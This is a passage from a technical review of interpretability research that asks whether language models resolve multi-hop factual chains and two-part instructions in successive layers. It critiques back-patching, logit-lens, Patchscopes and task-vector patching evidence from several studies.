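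The criterion is lenient because it allows so many attempts. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed in 39% of questions in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. The real figures would be lower because neighbouring pairs give similar results, but "some back-patch works" still needs a baseline. A good baseline would be the same number of attempts with a state from an unrelated question, or with random changes of the same size. Biran and colleagues report no such comparison.

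The successful back-patches followed a pattern, though. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best from upper layers into lower ones. At "Imagine", it worked best from lower source layers and never worked into the highest target layers. We'd expect this pattern if extra layers helped. The 100% rate for questions that were already correct is much less informative, since it means only that at least one pair of layers preserved the right answer.

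A practical method would have to choose the layers in advance, as Biran and colleagues acknowledge. *Auto-Patching* (2025) kept the source and target five layers apart and varied the source. Accuracy was low for the earliest source layers, peaked at about layers 10 to 12 and then fell, so the gain from any fixed choice depends on picking a source layer within a fairly narrow range.

Even if back-patching reliably corrected wrong answers, that would not show what the saved state contributed. A state from a late layer may already contain part of the answer, and copying it to an earlier layer may only give the model more layers in which to strengthen that part. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) addresses this problem in Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly in loops. It moves a later loop's attention *query*, the vector that determines what information a token retrieves from other tokens,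 into an earlier loop, rather than moving whole hidden states. It also separates retrieval that fits the bridge from copying of the answer. Liu and colleagues instead explain back-patching as making up for weak recall in shallow layers.

### Giving lower layers access to higher ones

*Back Attention* (2025) reversed the order of the facts, as in "Imagine's performer's spouse", which makes the layer order easier to interpret. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model has all the information it needs by the word "Imagine", so it could already compute the answer, Yoko Ono, there, but Biran and colleagues looked for the answer only at the last token. In the reversed form, the model can't determine which fact about Lennon to retrieve until the last word.

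The study traced two-hop errors with *logit flow*, which tracks how the predicted word's score builds up across layers and positions, and used activation patching to test the order as well as observe it. For a single fact, it found four stages: the model enriches the subject's state with information about the subject, extracts attributes from it, enriches the state at the relation word, and extracts the final attribute from there. Two-hop failures often arose in the last stage, where the scores of competing answers conflicted. This only partly supports the idea that the bridge appears too late, since a bridge can appear in time and still score higher than the answer.

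The study then added a trained attention component that lets lower layers read the hidden states of higher ones. With it, a one-layer model matched a two-layer model, and four pretrained models improved on five datasets. This is stronger evidence than back-patching that access to these states helps, because the model gives one answer per question instead of hundreds. But the component adds trained parameters, so the gain could come from computation that the original model didn't do.

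### Tests with invented facts

A model may have read "John Lennon's wife Yoko Ono" next to "Imagine" many times in training, so it may remember the full chain. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ruled this out with invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. After fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on such facts, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o knew the single facts and could combine them in written steps, but performed at chance level when they had to answer directly. They often answered directly and correctly when one of the two facts was a real one from their original training.

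Balesni and colleagues tried to impose the right layer order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 only and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the model could find the bridge before needing it. The model still performed close to chance. They also trained it to make the bridge predictable from its state after layer 10, at the end of the phrase describing the bridge, but this didn't help either. Putting the facts in the right order is therefore not enough to make a model combine them.

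One explanation is that fine-tuning stores new facts in a form the second hop can't use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), which includes experiments on Qwen2.5, argues that fine-tuning itself makes the linking fact appear late.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a related problem in small models trained from scratch on separate facts, a → b and b → c. When they replaced the token b in the second hop with the hidden state the model had produced for the first, the model could not continue to c. It had learned b as an output and as an input, but nothing in its training required the two representations to match. Adding training examples in which the model repeats b, called the *identity bridge*, made two-hop answers possible.

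The repaired models weren't necessarily reasoning in two steps. Lin and colleagues showed this with a model that has a single layer and only adds up a row of scores for each input token. For a question with subject a and relations r1 and r2, the score of a candidate answer c is

score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r1, c) + W(r2, c).

The relations mainly select the right type of answer, and the subject's row already favours the correct c, because training on b → b and b → c transfers b's preference for c to a. The model never works out b and then looks up c. Accuracy was high when each subject had only one possible first relation, but it fell as the number of relations rose to nine, since a sum of separate scores can't represent which relation goes with which subject. A standard GPT-2-style model had a similar fall in accuracy and a similar structure in its scores, so Lin and colleagues infer that it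 used the same kind of shortcut. Stronger regularisation, which limits the model's weights, brought the first-hop state closer to b's own state and restored much of the accuracy.

They found signs of the same shortcut in larger pretrained models that they fine-tuned on single facts. Fine-tuning made the correct city more probable when the prompt left out the linking relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of", especially for questions that the model had newly learned to answer. The filter that Biran and colleagues used would miss a weak version of this shortcut, because it removes a question only if the model gives the right answer to the shortened prompt. Lin and colleagues used patching to test whether the second hop can use the first hop's result, but they did not compare the layers at which b and c first appear.

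### Following both entities through a trained model

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can use the bridge. The researchers both measured the order in which results appear and intervened on it. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with many two-hop questions, each made up of three tokens: a subject, a first relation and a second relation.

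With the logit lens, they followed the bridge at the first relation and the answer at the second. By layer 5, the bridge had a high probability at the first relation. From layer 6, the answer's probability rose at the second relation, while the probability of the relation token itself fell. They then ran two interventions:

- **Replacing the bridge.** They replaced the layer-5 state at the first relation with a state for the same entity from a different fact. Once the model had learned to generalise, it usually still gave the right answer, but random noise in the same place made accuracy collapse. They also took the second relation's state from a question with a different answer, so that the correct answer could not already be stored there.
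- **Cutting the connection.** When they stopped the second relation from attending to the first in layers 6 to 8, accuracy fell to almost zero. Doing so in lower layers had almost no effect.

The two results show that the second hop reads the bridge from the first relation's position after layer 5. Merin ran a similar test in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, where swapping the country redirected the model's answer about a capital.

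Zhang and colleagues also repeated the logit-lens reading earlier in training, when the model had memorised the two-hop questions in its training set but could not yet answer new ones. At that stage, the answer became probable at a layer where the bridge had not yet clearly formed. With the same architecture and training data, the answer therefore came first while the model was memorising, and the bridge came first once it had generalised.

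However, the model failed on questions whose second fact it had seen only on its own, never in a two-hop question, even though its lower layers formed the bridge correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers had learned to turn an already identified entity into an output, but not to look up a new fact about it. When they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that both hops used the same weights, accuracy on these questions rose from near zero to between 54% and 97%, depending on the model type, the data and whether the first fact had also never appeared in a two-hop question.

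### What two facts can't separate

A two-hop question has one intermediate value, and in these experiments it appears most clearly at a different token from the answer. Lennon and Ono therefore differ in both hop and position. A model might add associated information to the names in any sentence in its lower layers, and assemble any answer at the last token in its upper layers. Lennon would then appear early at "Imagine" because the song is strongly associated with him, whether or not the question required him.

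Researchers could check this by asking questions that don't need the performer, such as what year "Imagine" came out. If Lennon became readable at the same token and in the same layer, his early appearance would not be evidence of a first hop. Comparing the two entities at the same token would remove the difference in position, but Biran and colleagues' results at the last token were evenly split on which came first. With only one bridge, researchers can't see whether successive hops use successive groups of layers, so Liu and colleagues turned to longer chains.

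## Does the order hold when the chain is longer than two facts?

A longer chain has several bridge entities, so researchers can check whether each hop uses later layers than the hop before it. Two studies that did this reached opposite conclusions. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on invented chains of up to four facts and found that the hops ran in order from lower to higher layers. Liu and colleagues studied chains of real facts in two ordinary pretrained models, and in one of them the answer to four-hop questions usually became readable before the first bridge entity. The order seems to hold in models that had to learn to follow chains. In pretrained models, the reversed order probably comes partly from the measurement and partly from answers that the models reach without following the chain.

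### Chains of invented facts

Yao and colleagues invented 500 people, divided them into five tiers of 100, and linked each person to random people in the next tier through 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". Because the links were random, a model could reliably identify someone four links away only by combining facts. They trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from random starting weights. The training data contained every individual fact, along with questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and their answers. The test questions combined the same facts in ways the training questions had not.

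To find where a model works out each hop, they examined one that answered all the four-hop test questions correctly. At every layer and token, they trained four linear probes, one for the person reached after each hop. With 100 candidates per hop, guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The probes could identify all four people only at the last token, the space after "Answer:", and had low accuracy at all other tokens. Replacing hidden states at the tokens between the name and the last token had no significant effect on the answer. Reading only the last position is therefore enough to find the intermediate results in this model.

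The main experiment used a form of activation patching that isolates one hop at a time. To test the first hop, it paired each question with another that had a different first person but the same second, third and fourth people. It then copied the second question's hidden state at the last token, after one layer, into the run on the original question.

- If the model has not yet done the second hop at that layer, the copied state holds the wrong first person. The later layers apply the original question's second relation to that person and usually arrive at a wrong answer.
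- If the model has already done the second hop, the copied state holds the right second person, and the swap does little harm.

The drop in the probability of the correct answer therefore marks the layers where the model still depends on the first person. Averaged over 3,000 test questions, the drop for the first person was largest at layer 1 and small in higher layers. The drop for the second person was mainly at layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth people continued this pattern. The model also did not begin to read the fourth relation (for example, "the advisor of") until about layer 4, when it was ready to use it.

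This is stronger evidence than the order in which the people become readable, because it shows where the answer depends on each person. The model could instead have used *pointer doubling*, in which each step combines two stretches of the chain. It would then find who is one link away, then two, then four, without ever working out the person three links away. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reports that adding one layer to small trained models roughly doubled the number of hops they could handle, as pointer doubling predicts, although the signs were less clear for the shallowest models. Yao and colleagues' model used all four people in turn, but they traced only one task and training setup in this detail, and the model was small.

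### What the longer chains cost

The model needed far more training questions to learn longer chains. In the set with 500 people, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for 99.9% accuracy, but the model needed 200,000 questions for three hops and 2 million for four. With 1 million four-hop questions, its accuracy was only 6.3%. In a smaller set with 250 people and 10 relations, it needed 4,000 questions for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four.

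Yao and colleagues attributed the amount of training data needed to the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 20 × 20 = 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop ones, cut the number of examples needed for four-hop questions from 2 million to 100,000. The lookup for each hop then built on the earlier ones, whereas in the model trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three hops emerged at around the same training step.

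The number of layers also mattered. The table gives test accuracy on the smaller set for models with two to five layers, each trained on as many questions as a 12-layer model needed.

| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

In each row, a model with one more layer than the number of hops reached at least 95% accuracy. Yao and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and a shallower model might do better with more data. The two-layer model also reached 25% accuracy on four hops, well above the 2% expected from guessing, so a model can get some long chains right without a layer for each hop.

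They also proved a lower bound on depth. For a model with L layers, H attention heads per layer, hidden states of d numbers and p bits per number, answering k-hop questions requires, for some sets of relations,

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H).

The proof relies on a limit to how many bits about the relations each layer can pass to the tokens after the name. The number of different overall mappings that k relations can produce, meanwhile, may grow exponentially with k. The proof assumes that what the model attends to doesn't depend on the name in the question.

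The bound is very loose for real models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and hidden states of 768 numbers, so at 16-bit precision the denominator is about 1.18 million, and a single layer would satisfy the bound for any chain shorter than that. The evidence that a four-hop question needs about five layers comes from the experiments. The theorem shows only that, in the worst case, the depth of a fixed-width model must eventually grow in proportion to the chain's length.

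### Chains of real facts

Liu and colleagues objected that such results come from models trained on chains, and that the evidence from ordinary pretrained models was mostly limited to two hops. The view they challenged is widespread, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey from the same month, describes multi-hop reasoning as a layered process limited mainly by depth. Liu and colleagues call the strict version of this view, in which successive groups of layers resolve successive hops, the *hop-aligned circuit hypothesis*.

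The questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built to test whether editing one fact in a model also changes the answers that depend on it. They sampled chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 37 common relations and only the most heavily linked 20% of entities. They removed chains containing a fact that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, could not recall, and had ChatGPT write three questions for each remaining chain. One chain runs from the film WALL-E to its creator Andrew Stanton, to his employer Pixar, to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville, and one of its questions is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

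Liu and colleagues ran the questions on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and kept those for which the model answered both the whole question and every single-fact question correctly. This left 233 two-hop, 133 three-hop and 42 four-hop questions for GPT-J, and 609, 330 and 275 for Llama 3. GPT-J's four-hop results therefore exclude the 638 four-hop questions that it got wrong.

They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject's name ("WALL-E") and at the last token of the question, and recorded the first layer at which Patchscopes found each entity. The table compares the first bridge entity at the subject with the answer at the last token. For each question, the filtered columns leave out the 90% of Patchscopes texts least similar to that question.

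| Model and hops | First bridge, all texts | Answer, all texts | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |
| Llama 3, two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3, three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3, four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |

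The answer appears before the bridge only for Llama 3 on four hops. For GPT-J on four hops, the bridge appears about four layers before the answer, and the gap grows to seven layers after filtering. The averages therefore don't support a general claim that longer chains reverse the order.

The reversal is more widespread in other comparisons. In Llama 3's three-hop questions, the answer appears at the last token at layer 4.64, before the second bridge entity (Pixar, in the example) appears at the subject at layer 7.41. In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the order at the last token alone is fully reversed, with the answer at layer 4.24 and the third, second and first bridges at 6.08, 13.18 and 19.43. But a model can follow the chain without copies of the bridges at the last token, as the two-hop results of Biran and colleagues suggested, so their late appearance there is weak evidence that the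 model doesn't follow the chain.

In Liu and colleagues' question-by-question comparison for Llama 3, the answer appeared in a strictly earlier layer than the first bridge in 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions. With ties included, the rates were 42.6%, 58.9% and 80.2%. The strict rate is clearly higher for four-hop questions (95% confidence interval 61.0% to 77.4%) than for two-hop questions (31.5% to 43.3%).

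In two-hop questions, the bridge appears 5.5 layers before the answer on average, but the answer still comes first in more than a third of individual questions. Liu and colleagues' statement that they observed no inversion is therefore true only of the averages. The order reverses either because the readings are noisy or because the model often reaches the answer by another route. If noise alone can reverse the order in a third of the questions, the rise from 37% to 70% still needs explaining.

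The 81 reversed questions also make up a smaller share, 29% instead of 69.8%, when the total is all 275 four-hop questions answered correctly and not just the 116 in which Patchscopes found both entities.

### The recall-and-extract account

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by building on earlier work in which a model first recalls facts about a subject and then extracts the one it needs. They propose that MLPs in shallow layers recall many related facts at once, each with some probability. Recall is *vertical* when higher layers build on lower ones at the same token, and *horizontal* when the preceding text makes a fact likely at a later token. The last token can therefore hold a weak version of "Emeryville" before any layer has computed "Andrew Stanton". Attention in deeper layers then selects the answer from the recalled facts.

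They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

The probability that the model gives the answer is approximately a sum over the routes it could take: P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × P(bridge 1 | subject) × … × P(answer | last bridge) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct route) + other routes. Here P(chain) and P(direct) are the probabilities that the model uses each route, and the bridges are the intermediate results between the subject and the answer.

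The formula gives a reason for inversions to increase with chain length. If each hop succeeds with probability 0.8, a two-hop chain succeeds with probability 0.64 and a four-hop chain with probability 0.41. A direct association doesn't depend on every hop, so it can contribute more to the answer as the chain gets longer. But Liu and colleagues don't estimate how much weight either route has in their models, and without those weights the account is consistent with either the bridge or the answer appearing first.

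To test the account, they ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the representation of the subject's name. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They did this at the subject and at the last five tokens, for whole hidden states and separately for MLP and attention outputs.

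- In GPT-J, replacing activations at the last tokens in shallow layers did more damage than replacing them at the subject, and the damage increased with the number of hops.
- In Llama 3, replacing activations at the last tokens did much less damage than replacing them at the subject.
- Replacing the output of deep attention layers at the last token lowered the probability of the answer, and more so for longer chains.

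They conclude that early recall at the last token acts like an intuition, which biases the choice of answer more in weaker models and on longer questions.

The deep-attention result fits the extraction half of the account, but it would also fit a model that follows the chain and retrieves the last bridge late. The shallow results fit the recall half less well. Llama 3 is the model whose average order reverses on four hops, but the early states at its last tokens matter least. Those states matter most in GPT-J, where the first bridge appears well before the answer. If the early answer that Patchscopes finds in Llama 3 were guiding the model's choice, we would expect the early states to matter more in Llama 3 than in GPT-J.

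The intervention also can't show what the early states contain. They differ between the noisy and normal runs because of the information attention has brought from the subject. That information could be the name WALL-E, a vague association with animated films or the answer itself, and losing any of these could lower the probability of "Emeryville". Yao and colleagues' test can show which hop a state serves because their paired questions differ in one specific person.

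### How much of the inversion is measurement?

The readings at the subject token provide a check on Patchscopes itself. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, Patchscopes found the answer at the subject token at layer 2.63 on average, but found the subject only at layer 5.34. Taken literally, the state for "WALL-E" would contain Emeryville almost three layers before it contained WALL-E. The two averages may cover different questions, but accidental matches are more likely, especially since filtering within each question moved the answer from layer 2.63 to 6.79.

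At the last token, the answer to the four-hop questions moved much less, from layer 4.24 to 5.10. With a filter that instead removed the least similar 90% of texts across the whole dataset, it moved to 5.76. The first bridge was then at 5.93, so the answer's lead shrank to 0.17 layers. The order stays reversed with both filters, as Liu and colleagues say, but this lead is too small to tell whether the answer appears first or the two appear together.

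The filters may also keep some accidental matches, because they rank texts by similarity to the question, and a random text about a country resembles a question about a country. If long chains end in a country or a well-known city more often than in a person, the answer would match by chance more often than the first bridge. A control that searches for the answer to an unrelated question would detect this only if both answers were the same type of entity.

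Comparing two token positions is reasonable because the layer-order prediction also covers bridges at earlier tokens, but the model may have formed the bridge at a token other than those two. In "WALL-E's creator", as in "Imagine's performer's spouse", the relation comes after the name, so the natural place to look for the bridge, Andrew Stanton, is the word "creator", which is neither the subject nor the last token. In "the creator of WALL-E", the relation comes first, so the subject is a sensible place to look. MQuAKE contains both kinds of wording, and searching every token could only move the first bridge to an earlier layer or leave it where it is.

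The answer may also be readable at the last token without being the result of the model's computation, either because Patchscopes completes the final hop in its own layers or because the model has made an early guess. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested two-hop MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, stopping all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a given layer upwards. The model lost 16% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 16, and 5% when it began at layer 18. Liu and colleagues had found the answers to two-hop questions at layer 10.11 on average, which suggests that in some questions the model still uses the bridge several layers after the answer usually becomes readable.

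### Why training could produce different mechanisms

The same experiment also supports Liu and colleagues' claim that models can answer correctly without the chain. When the researchers cut the connection to the bridge from early layers, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models lost 40% to 48% of their correct answers. When the answers survived, some models may have moved the bridge to another token first, but others probably reached the answer by association. The experiment includes Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, so the mixture of routes is not limited to older models.

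Ordinary pretraining encourages models to learn such associations. Text about WALL-E often mentions Pixar, and text about Pixar may mention Emeryville, so linking all three helps a model predict the next word, even if it doesn't learn to look them up in order. Zhong and colleagues chose popular entities, which makes these links more likely. Liu and colleagues excluded questions for which the model didn't know one of the facts, but a model can know all four facts and still answer from an association between the first and the last. They don't report removing questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, as Biran and colleagues did.

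Associations of this kind are of little use in Yao and colleagues' task, because the links are random and the test questions are new. The model is also trained to answer hundreds of thousands of chained questions, while ordinary text rarely requires a four-hop answer with no steps written out. Even then, the model learned to look up each hop only when it had enough data. With half of the 2 million questions, it learned almost nothing that carried over to new ones. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the amount of data needed.

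Models may also differ in how they handle chains whose facts are in the question. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that later layers combine earlier results, but their evidence came partly from MQuAKE, and they averaged over all the tokens of each written answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) instead used short stories about family relationships, varied the number of hops and looked only at one-token answers. Its results partly disagree with those of Csordás and colleagues. Because the model reads every fact in the prompt and has nothing to recall, the stories are closer to a test of following a chain than MQuAKE is.

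*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen3-8B and trained it on two- to five-hop questions about fictional facts. Accuracy on these questions rose from 41.2% to 97.4%, and accuracy on six-hop questions, which were not in the training, rose from 23% to 88%. The model therefore had enough layers for these chains before the training, but often didn't use them to follow the chain to the end. Running Yao and colleagues' paired-question test on the model before and after training would show whether the training also put the hops in layer order.

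## Do models carry out two-part instructions one part after the other?

Every step in the chains of facts was a lookup, but a step can also be an operation on a word, such as finding its opposite or changing its spelling. A model asked for the opposite of "fast", with a capital letter, should answer "Slow". If it works in two steps, "slow" should become readable before "Slow". *Internal Chain-of-Thought* tested 15 tasks of this kind and concluded that models carry out the parts in order, layer by layer. Its readings show intermediate words before final ones. But two of its three experiments measure when a model works out what it has to do, not when it does it. And wherever the intermediate word isn't already in the question, the second part only changes that word's spelling or language.

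### Fifteen tasks learned from examples

Each prompt gives five worked examples of the whole task, such as "good" with the answer "Bad", and ends with a new word. It contains no instructions, so the model has to infer both parts of the task from the examples, which never show an intermediate word such as "bad". Yang and colleagues generated 500 prompts per task, repeated the experiments with five random seeds, and used four models from 2023 or 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

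| Category | Tasks | Example | Result of the first part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, then change the letters | 5 | fast → Slow | slow |
| Select from a list, then recall | 4 | artistic, captain, bring → creative | artistic |
| Select from a list, then change the letters | 2 | spicy, cowardly, hoop → h | hoop |
| Recall, then translate | 4 | Cenepa River → Pérou | Peru |

Following earlier work, Yang and colleagues divide the model's job into two phases. The model first condenses the examples into a *task vector*, a hidden state that represents the rule, and then applies the rule to the new word. They claim that in the first phase the model learns the rules for the two parts from the examples at different depths, and that in the second it applies them one after the other.

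The layer-order prediction concerns values, so only the claim about applying the rules bears on it. A model might pick up the antonym rule by layer 10 and the capital-letter rule by layer 15, then produce "Slow" at layer 18 without ever forming "slow". The order in which it picks up the rules limits what follows only in that it can't apply a rule before it has read it. *Opening the Black Box* doesn't distinguish picking up rules from applying them when it cites the study as evidence that models execute subtasks at different depths.

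### When the model picks up each rule

To find out when a model has taken what it needs from the examples, Yang and colleagues used *layer-from context masking*, which they took from *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024). The method blocks attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. Before attention decides how much token i takes from token j, it gives the pair a score, and the method changes that score to

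score(i, j) + mask(j), where mask(j) = −∞ if token j belongs to the examples, and 0 otherwise.

Attention gives a weight of zero to any token whose score is −∞. From the layer where this masking starts, the model can use only the information already stored in the remaining tokens.

If the block starts at the first layer, the model gets the word "fast" without the examples that show what to do with it, and its answers are useless. If the block starts near the top, the model has already processed the examples and answers "Slow". Between these extremes, Yang and colleagues found that the models went through a stage of giving an intermediate answer such as "slow", which would not happen if they picked up the whole task at once. When accuracy is plotted against the layer where the block starts, the curve for the intermediate answer falls while the curve for the final answer rises. Yang and colleagues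 take the point where the curves cross as the boundary between learning one rule and learning the other.

The X-shape is good evidence that the two rules don't become available together, but not that the model starts reading one rule later than the other. Most words in ordinary text have no capital letter, so a model with weak evidence for both rules may well answer "slow" by default. The model would then need to do more reading for the capital-letter rule, even if it began reading both rules in the same layer.

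The early answer can also come from either part of the instruction. For "fast", Yang and colleagues count both "slow" (the antonym alone) and "Fast" (the capital letter alone) as intermediate answers. This matters little here because a model could reach "Slow" through either word. But in the task that asks for the capital of the last country in a list, the intermediate answers include the capital of the *first* country, which is not a step toward the correct answer. A model that outputs it has applied the right rule to the wrong item, so the result is not the kind of intermediate value that the layer-order prediction is about.

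Yang and colleagues repeated the masking with written instructions from TRACE, a benchmark whose prompts state a task and a list of constraints. In one prompt, the task is to introduce Beijing, and the constraints are to use JSON and avoid subjective opinions. They chose 69 prompts that all had constraints on inclusion, output format, and tone and style. They masked only the constraints in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from a given layer upwards, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, score from 0 to 10 how well each answer met each constraint.

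The score for output format rose sharply when the block started between layers 17 and 20, while the scores for the other two constraints rose gradually. So this model seems to pick up formatting requirements late and in a narrow band of layers. The result can't support the layer-order prediction, because neither writing in JSON nor writing in a formal tone produces a value that the other uses. The model also writes these answers over many forward passes, so they aren't direct answers.

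### Moving a rule into another prompt

Masking doesn't reveal whether the model holds each part as a separate rule. For that, Yang and colleagues introduced *cross-task patching*:

1. Run 100 prompts for the whole task and average the hidden states at the last token after a given layer.
2. Take a prompt for one part alone, with no worked examples, such as a single word whose antonym the model should give.
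3. Replace the hidden state at the last token of this prompt, after the same layer, with the average, and check whether the model now gives the right answer.

The test words did not appear in the prompts that supplied the average, so the average can't have contained the answers. The measure of success is the *subtask vector strength*,

strength = (P − Z) / (E − Z),

where P is the accuracy with the patch at the best layer, Z is the accuracy with neither examples nor patch, and E is the accuracy with five ordinary examples of that part. If a patch raised accuracy from 10% to 82% and examples raised it to 90%, the strength would be 72/80, or 0.9.

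The main results cover six tasks in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Strength of first part | Strength of second part |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capital letter | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital of a country, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last country in a list, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then its antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last word in a list, then its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

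These 12 scores average 0.66, the same average that Yang and colleagues report. Across all 15 tasks, the scores in their appendix average 0.60 for the same model and between 0.48 and 0.57 for the other three models.

The mean score of 0.66 combines strong transfer of one rule with weak transfer of the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stronger part of each task averages 0.95 across the 15 tasks, while the weaker part averages 0.25 and never exceeds 0.49. The averaged hidden state therefore holds one rule almost completely and only a fraction of the other. The gap is most extreme in the tasks that ask for a landmark's country in French or Spanish, where the translation part scores 0.02 or less in all four models, although the models have to answer in that language. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weaker rule may depend on the type of subtask, or that the model may apply it in a way entangled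 with the first result.

The second part scores higher than the first only in the six tasks that start from a list, and those high scores have a simpler explanation than separate rules. The prompt for "capital of a country" contains only one country, which is therefore also the last. A hidden state that held only the whole rule, "capital of the last country", would score just as well as one that held "capital" separately. The antonym score of 0.91 in the Spanish task is better evidence for separate rules, because the whole rule would have produced a Spanish word, which is wrong for the antonym part alone.

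None of these scores measures the order of the two parts. Yang and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each part, and the strength records only the accuracy at that layer. It's also unclear what the patch transfers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, patching may be more like giving the model one blended example than an abstract rule.

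A rule can also take effect many layers before its result becomes readable. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied 12 one-part tasks, including antonyms and capitals, in six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Adding a vector extracted from worked examples changed the models' answers most effectively at layers 2 to 8, but the logit lens could read correct answers only at layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the added vector worked even though at no layer did the correct answer appear in the lens's top ten often enough to count as readable. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in five of those ten cases. We therefore can't use the layer where adding the vector works best to estimate where the model forms the result.

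### When the model applies each rule

The logit-lens experiment is the only one of the three that tests the layer-order prediction directly. At the last token, after each layer, Yang and colleagues ranked all the words in the model's vocabulary by their score under the lens and noted the ranks of "slow", "Fast" and "Slow". They summarised the ranks over N prompts with the *mean reciprocal rank*:

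MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

A word in first place contributes 1, a word in second place 0.5, and a word in hundredth place 0.01. The measure needs no threshold, and words ranked just below first still count for something. It mostly reflects how often a word is at or near the top, since moving from rank 1,000 to rank 100 adds less than 0.01.

Yang and colleagues report the same pattern across the tasks. The intermediate answer reaches its highest MRR in the middle layers, and the final answer overtakes it a few layers later. Their main example is the task that asks for a country's capital in lower case. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Paris" rises first and "paris" then replaces it. The intermediate value clearly comes first here if we order the values by where the curves cross.

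Going from "Paris" to "paris" may not be a step of reasoning. The model may have worked out which city it needs, and the lens may have displayed that city in its most common spelling until the last layers settled the form of the output. In that case, the model would combine the city and the lower-case rule at the end, without needing either one to work out the other. The lens also tends to settle later on rare tokens, which would produce the same order, because ordinary text has far more "Paris" than "paris" and far more "slow" than "Slow". We could test this by checking which other words rise with "Paris". If the lens is showing the city itself, other spellings and foreign names for it should rise in the same layers, even though the examples never call for them.

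This objection applies to more of the benchmark than the two examples suggest. In nine of the 15 tasks, the model has to work out an intermediate word that the question doesn't contain. The second part changes upper or lower case in five of those nine, and translates the word into French or Spanish in the other four. Translation is the better test, because a formatting step can't turn "slow" into "lento". But the model may still choose the output language late, after it has worked out the meaning.

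In the other six tasks, the model selects an item from a list in the question. The intermediate value is already in the input, so the lens can show it even if the model has computed nothing. Four of the six tasks ask for the last item, which is also the last word the model has read, and in some older models the lens often favours the token just read. A high MRR for "hoop" in the middle layers is therefore very weak evidence that the model has selected "hoop" from the list.

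Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They chose pairs of clearly different subtasks, such as recall followed by a change of letters, which they think probably spreads the learning of the two rules further apart across the layers. They expect masking to separate the rules less well when there are more subtasks or more similar ones, and they cite the intertwined curves for inclusion and tone in TRACE as a sign of this. They also leave open whether the pattern holds in models larger than 8 billion parameters.

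### Do all two-part tasks show the intermediate value?

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) ran the closest re-test in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used 18 two-part tasks, gave ten worked examples per prompt and, like Yang and colleagues, left out any description of the task. Their main analysis covers the 12 tasks for which a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave enough correct answers. At each layer, they took the best reciprocal rank at any token of the question, whereas Yang and colleagues read only the last token. They also left out questions where two tracked words began with the same token, since the lens can't distinguish "modern" from "moderno" by their first token.

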